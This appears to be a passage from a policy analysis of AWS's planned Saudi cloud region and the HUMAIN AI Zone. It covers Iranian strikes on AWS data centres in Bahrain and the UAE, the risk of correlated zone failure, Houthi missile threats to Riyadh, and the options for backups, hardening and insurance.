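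Limiting the number of chips would do little to prevent this. For the authorities to check 10 million posts a day, each about 100 tokens long, they would need to process roughly 12,000 tokens a second, which a dozen modern GPUs could handle with a mid-sized model. Saudi Arabia already has far more GPUs than that, and could buy Chinese chips for such a small system.

The chips could still help with more demanding work, such as analysing video from thousands of cameras or listening to phone calls across the country. The United States could ban these uses in HUMAIN's licence, and BIS's policy since 2020 has been to consider human rights when it reviews applications. The Commerce Department's statement on HUMAIN mentioned security and reporting but not human rights.

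A ban would also be difficult to enforce. An inspector can count GPUs, but would need access to customer records and software to find out what the chips are being used for, and the customer might be the Saudi interior ministry. If AWS controlled the AI Zone, it could refuse such work under its own terms, but this would be much harder for HUMAIN, whose two owners are state-controlled.

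## Iran's strikes on AWS data centres and the risk to the Saudi sites

Iranian strikes in March and April 2026 put AWS's Bahrain region out of service and badly damaged its UAE region. Some customers permanently lost data stored only there. The Saudi region will have the same three-zone design and be within range of the same weapons. It is also due to open while the Houthis, an Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, are firing missiles at Riyadh.

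### From the first drones to the lost data

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, drones hit two AWS data centres in the UAE. Soon afterwards, another drone landed near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it, as Fortune (2026) reported.

According to AWS's status page, reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, the strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and putting out the fires caused water damage. The two UAE sites were in different availability zones, so the attack badly impaired two of that region's three zones. It also affected one zone in Bahrain.

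Customers had trouble with rented servers, file storage, databases and the web console for managing their AWS accounts. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments. The Stack reported that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and online platform were unavailable, although the bank blamed a regional IT disruption and did not name AWS.

AWS was slow to explain the cause. For the first 24 hours in the UAE, it said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire", according to EnterpriseAM. In Bahrain, it reported a "localized power issue" and did not confirm the drone strike until more than 18 hours after its first notice, going by the times in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). In the meantime, it advised customers to use the other Bahrain zones, which is good advice in a power cut but kept their data in a region that could be attacked again. AWS first suggested copying data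 out of the region about 16 hours after the problems began.

Customers in Bahrain then had about a month to leave. At the end of March, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which controls most of the country's missiles, threatened American technology companies. A day later, an Iranian strike hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services* (Kanchwala, 2026) identified the site as a building in Hamala, owned by the telecommunications company Batelco, that houses AWS equipment. Amazon declined to comment at the time, but has since said that its Bahrain region became unavailable when a second zone failed in April.

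On 30 April, AWS told customers that repairs in Bahrain and the UAE would take several months. The Times of Israel's *Amazon says Bahrain, UAE cloud regions damaged in Iran war* reported that AWS had also stopped billing there. On 15 September, AWS announced that much of the data was permanently lost.

| | Bahrain region | UAE region |
|---|---|---|
| Zones damaged in March | One | Two of three |
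| Later developments | Second zone lost in April; whole region unavailable | AWS listed all three zones as affected by September |
| Data AWS cannot restore | Anything held only in the region | Anything held only in one zone, mec1-az2 |
| Next update | Early 2027 | "In the coming months" |

Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) reported that AWS had lost several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE. AWS's September notices refer to zones, which can each contain several data centres, so the number of ruined buildings is unclear. AWS has not disclosed how many customers lost data or how much they lost, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. AWS said most customers had already moved, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

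There may have been another attack in between. On 21 July, the IRGC said its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) described the claim as unverified. BTW Media found no new damage reported on AWS's status page, but the region was already down. The e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks later reported in *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026) that Bloomberg had used satellite images to confirm damage at two Amazon sites, though the images did not show how severe it was. A July strike could explain why AWS still expected in April to restore the region but had given up on its data by September.

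AWS does not appear to have published any notices since the September ones, which are the latest entries in Sentivel's copy of the status page. That copy lists major outages in both regions.

### Iran's stated reasons

The IRGC said it attacked Amazon in March for supporting the US military, according to Haranas. In April, it called the strike retaliation for assassinations, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. In July, it cited the American bombing of a nuclear plant under construction at Darkhovin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

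The later reasons are more worrying for Saudi Arabia. If Iran attacked only data centres that did military work, AWS could lower the risk by keeping such work out of the kingdom. But if Iran is retaliating against the United States, any building that belongs to a well-known American company could be a target, even a data centre that stores hospital records.

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, considered it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE data centres on purpose. Iran's other strikes had been fairly precise, and its drones could easily hit a building that large. After the March attacks, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia. The first four have opened or promised cloud regions in Saudi Arabia, and the AI Zone would put Nvidia's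 chips in a facility that AWS runs.

### Why three zones were not enough

Availability zones protect well against accidents because accidents are mostly independent. A fire in one data centre doesn't make a fire in another 50 kilometres away more likely. But a country that wants to shut down a cloud region has a reason to attack all of its zones.

Suppose each zone has a 2.5% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and a customer keeps a full copy of its data in all three.

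- **Independent accidents:** the chance of losing all three copies is 0.025 × 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 64,000.
- **A shared cause:** suppose the only danger is a war, which has a 5% chance of reaching the region that year and would destroy each zone with a probability of 50%. Each zone's own risk is still 2.5%, but the chance of losing all three is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 160.

These percentages are only illustrative. The table extends the example to other numbers of copies, assuming an independent 1% risk for a copy abroad.

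| Where the customer keeps copies | Chance of losing everything: accidents | Chance of losing everything: war |
|---|---|---|
| One zone | 1 in 40 | 1 in 40 |
| Two zones | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 80 |
| Three zones | 1 in 64,000 | 1 in 160 |
| Four zones | 1 in 2.6 million | 1 in 320 |
| Three zones and one region abroad | 1 in 6.4 million | 1 in 16,000 |

Each extra zone makes a total loss from an accident 40 times less likely, but only halves the risk from war. Keeping one copy in a distant country cuts the war risk by a factor of 100.

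Some real cloud services can fail sooner than this because they need more than one working zone. After the UAE strikes, customers could save and retrieve new files in S3, Amazon's storage service, but AWS could not fully restore access to older files without repairing the damaged sites. This is probably because S3 spreads coded pieces of each file across the zones, leaving enough to rebuild the file if one zone fails but not necessarily if two do. In the war example, the chance of losing at least two of the three zones is 1 in 40, the same as the chance of losing everything if it is kept in a single zone.

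The remaining zones also had problems. Some services in the third UAE zone depended on the other two, and AWS restricted the launch of new servers across the region, probably because so many customers needed them at once. In Bahrain, the software company Kong tried to move its service to the undamaged zones on 2 March, but critical AWS services were not responding, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). AWS had reported damage to only one Bahrain zone at that point.

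Customers that waited to see how bad the damage was risked losing the chance to copy their data elsewhere. The database company MongoDB warned in a notice, *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), that its customers' systems in Bahrain could no longer be moved or backed up.

### How exposed the Saudi sites are

Riyadh is about 600 kilometres from the nearest part of Iran, roughly three times as far as Bahrain or Abu Dhabi. A typical Iranian attack drone flies at about 185 kilometres an hour, so it would need more than three hours to reach Riyadh but only about an hour to reach Bahrain. The extra time gives Saudi forces more chances to shoot it down. Distance helps much less against ballistic missiles, which cover 600 kilometres in well under ten minutes.

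AWS has not named the region's city. Jeddah is more than twice as far from Iran as Riyadh is, but it is closer to the Houthis, who are roughly 700 kilometres to its south. Every large Saudi city is within range of at least one of them.

Iran has attacked Saudi Arabia repeatedly in this war. Its strikes damaged the US embassy in Riyadh, and it fired at Prince Sultan Air Base, which hosts American forces a little over 100 kilometres from the centre of the capital. On 2 March, debris from intercepted drones started a fire at the Ras Tanura oil refinery. Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied responsibility. There appear to be no reports of a strike on a Saudi data centre, unlike in Bahrain and the UAE, but AWS had no working region in Saudi Arabia for Iran to hit.

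The Houthis have since become the more immediate danger. Saudi forces shot down drones heading for Riyadh in late September, according to Pavithran's *Saudi Arabia intercepts Houthi drones headed for Riyadh, missile near Khamis Mushait* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *Coalition Continues to Intercept Houthi Terrorist Attacks* (2026) reported that debris from two intercepted cruise missiles fell in the city in October. The National's *Saudi Arabia intercepts wave of retaliatory Houthi attacks* (2026) described two ballistic missiles fired towards the capital on 26 November, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Downs Houthi Missiles Headed Towards Riyadh, Eastern Region* (2026) described another on 29 November.

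On 3 December, debris from an intercepted missile tore a hole across the upper floors of an office tower in Riyadh's Olaya business district and wounded four people. Al-Monitor's *Attack hits centre of Saudi capital for first time in Houthi war* (2026) called it the first attack to hit the centre of the city. An earlier Al-Monitor report, *Saudis down missiles targeting capital after Yemen port strikes* (2026), had already mentioned strikes on skyscrapers there and concluded that the kingdom had "struggled to shield even its most sensitive infrastructure".

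Two days later, Saudi forces destroyed another missile headed for the Riyadh area, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi Arabia destroyed ballistic missile launched by Houthis towards Riyadh*. Cheriyan (2026) reported in *Saudi-led coalition launches response as Houthis threaten strikes targeting Riyadh* that the Houthis were threatening further strikes on the capital and that one of their missiles had hit a pier on a Saudi island in the Red Sea.

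Saudi air defence is experienced and well supplied. In January 2026, the United States approved the sale of 730 Patriot interceptor missiles and related equipment for $9 billion. Most of the reported attacks on Riyadh failed, although the reports rely heavily on the Saudi-led coalition, which has a reason to stress its successes. Even if the defences stop 90% of incoming missiles, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 88%. The defenders also have to protect airports, oil plants, power stations and military bases, and data centres may not be among their top priorities.

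A successful interception can still do damage, as happened at the Olaya tower. Data centres are especially vulnerable to near misses because much of their cooling equipment, backup generators and transformers is usually outdoors or on the roof. In Bahrain, a drone that landed near a data centre knocked out a zone.

AWS and HUMAIN have described the AI Zone as a single facility, so one well-aimed strike could stop all of it. In that respect it would be more fragile than the cloud region. At about $50 million per megawatt, the buildings and chips for its 50 megawatts would cost roughly $2.5 billion. Replacements could take years to arrive and would need US export licences. Data loss would be easier to avoid, since a company can keep copies of its models elsewhere and run them in another country if it can find enough chips.

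### The state of the war in early December

The conflict between the United States and Iran has not ended. The two countries signed a memorandum in June that was meant to stop the war, but in July President Trump declared the ceasefire "over" and both sides resumed strikes (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). By early November, American and Iranian officials were quietly negotiating to prevent another escalation (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*).

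ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described those talks as stalled in early December. The fighting was less intense than in March, but the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and six incidents involving tankers occurred in the area between 4 and 6 December. Iran's foreign minister said on 6 December that diplomacy was still possible, but that there was "no trust".

A peace agreement could make the Saudi region much safer within weeks. But AWS has to plan for buildings that will operate for 15 years or more, and Iran learned in 2026 that attacking data centres is cheap and effective. It could do so again in a later crisis.

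### What AWS has said about protecting the region

AWS does not appear to have said anything publicly about protecting the Saudi region from military attack. Its announcements describe only ordinary safeguards against accidents and intruders. It has not disclosed whether it strengthened the buildings, moved the zones further apart or stored spare equipment after the strikes. It also has not named a foreign region that Saudi customers should use for backup.

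Some secrecy is sensible, since detailed descriptions of a site's defences would help an attacker. But without revealing where anything is, AWS could, for example, publish which services would keep working after the loss of two zones and promise to tell customers within an hour if it suspected an attack.

Amazon confirmed the December opening on 31 August, although its Bahrain region had been down for months. Two weeks later, it told customers that their data in Bahrain was unrecoverable. AWS evidently judged the risk in Saudi Arabia acceptable, but it has not explained its reasoning.

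### Keeping data at home and a copy abroad

The safest technical option is to keep a copy in a distant country, but some Saudi rules restrict this. During the strikes, AWS advised customers to move to American, European or Asia-Pacific regions, depending on how much delay they could accept and where they were allowed to keep their data. A ministry barred from sending its files abroad could not follow that advice. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, by the telecommunications research firm TeleGeography, describes how such customers must choose between losing data in a missile strike and being fined for moving it abroad. It suggests that governments may eventually have to change their laws to allow foreign backups.

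Ukraine did so in February 2022, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and AWS then helped its government copy data to other countries. Saudi Arabia could create a similar exemption for emergencies, but it would need to take effect well before an attack, or many customers would not have enough time to move. Ukraine's biggest bank needed about 45 days, 50% longer than AWS's Bahrain customers had between the March strike and the loss of the region.

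Encrypted copies are a less drastic option. A Riyadh hospital could encrypt its records, send them to Frankfurt every night and keep the keys in the kingdom, so that neither AWS nor anyone who stole the copies could read them. It would lose at most a day's work if the Saudi region failed, and more frequent copying would cut that to minutes or seconds. The hospital would have to keep a second set of keys away from the AWS region, or the attack that destroyed its records would also make the backup unreadable.

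Encrypted patient records are probably still personal data under Saudi law, because the hospital can decrypt them, so it would still have to meet the conditions for sending data abroad. It would also have to decrypt the records in Frankfurt to reopen its systems there. A regulator could reasonably allow storage abroad in peacetime and decryption abroad only in an emergency.

For state secrets, a data embassy agreed between two governments is more realistic. Estonia has kept copies of important government databases in Luxembourg under a treaty signed in 2017. Saudi Arabia's published plans mostly concern the reverse, in which other countries would keep their data in the kingdom. To keep its own secrets abroad, Saudi Arabia would need a partner it trusts, far from Iran and preferably outside the reach of US courts if it wanted to limit American access.

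A customer can also stay within the law by using a second provider in Saudi Arabia, such as by running its systems on AWS and keeping a copy in Oracle's Jeddah region. If AWS's zones are near Riyadh, an attacker would then have to hit two companies in two distant cities. That is harder but quite possible, since Oracle is also on Iran's list. For Secret and Top Secret data, this may be the best option available until the rules change.

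### Hardened data centres

The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A thick concrete roof and a layer of earth would stop falling debris and most drones, though perhaps not a direct hit by a large missile. The computers would still need cooling equipment and power lines above ground, so a strike could shut the site down without damaging the servers. That would still be a big improvement, because AWS could repair the power supply and recover the data.

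If the Saudi cloud region opens in December, it is too late to put it underground. AWS could still build concrete walls around generators and transformers, put protective screens over rooftop equipment and keep spare transformers in the country. The spares may be the most useful, because new transformers take a long time to arrive.

The AI Zone has no announced site, so AWS and HUMAIN could design protection into it from the beginning. But building it underground would add months to a project that has little time to spare before 2028. Because the facility would mostly hold replaceable chips, they might reasonably accept the risk.

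### Who pays for the risk

Customers can store a copy of their data abroad fairly cheaply. AWS's standard storage price in the United States is about 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, so a hospital with 100 terabytes of records and scans would pay about $2,300 a month, plus a fee for moving the data. Keeping a complete second system running abroad, ready to take over within minutes, costs much more and can nearly double the bill. Most organisations would probably need that only for a few essential programs.

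Customers also bear most of the loss when data disappears. AWS's standard agreement excuses it from liability for failures caused by acts of war. The company stopped charging for the damaged regions and helped customers move, but these measures don't compensate customers for lost data.

The cost of insuring the buildings is not public. Commercial property insurance usually excludes war, so owners have to buy separate war cover, which becomes expensive or unavailable once fighting starts. If insurers charged 1% of the AI Zone's $2.5 billion value, the premium would be $25 million a year, about as much as the site's electricity costs. Amazon could absorb an uninsured loss, but HUMAIN could not, and its lenders may insist on cover.

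### More needed or more exposed

The outage in Bahrain strengthens the commercial case for the Saudi region. AWS opened the Bahrain region in 2019 and the UAE region in 2022, and they were the nearest choices for Saudi customers. With Bahrain down and the UAE still unreliable, those customers now have to use more distant regions, such as Mumbai or Frankfurt. Some banks and public bodies cannot easily do that, and customers that need low latency or local storage have few alternatives. A working region in the kingdom would solve this problem for them. Amazon said many customers were already running their applications successfully from other parts of the world, so not all of them will want to come back.

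The same facts make the region a more attractive target. It could be the only fully working AWS region in the Gulf, with Saudi government and banking systems concentrated in it, so an attack there would do more harm than one on a half-empty site in the UAE. Markovic concluded that AWS's Middle Eastern data centres would probably be attacked again. Large AI customers may also be hesitating. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI had not signed a lease in a planned five-gigawatt complex in the UAE more than a year after agreeing to take part, though the war may not be the only reason.

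For a business that can legally keep a copy of its data abroad, the need for a local cloud outweighs the danger. An attack might close its systems for a few days, but it could recover its data and move. A ministry that may not store anything outside the kingdom would be making a mistake if it relied on AWS alone while missiles are still falling on Riyadh, however badly it needs a local cloud.
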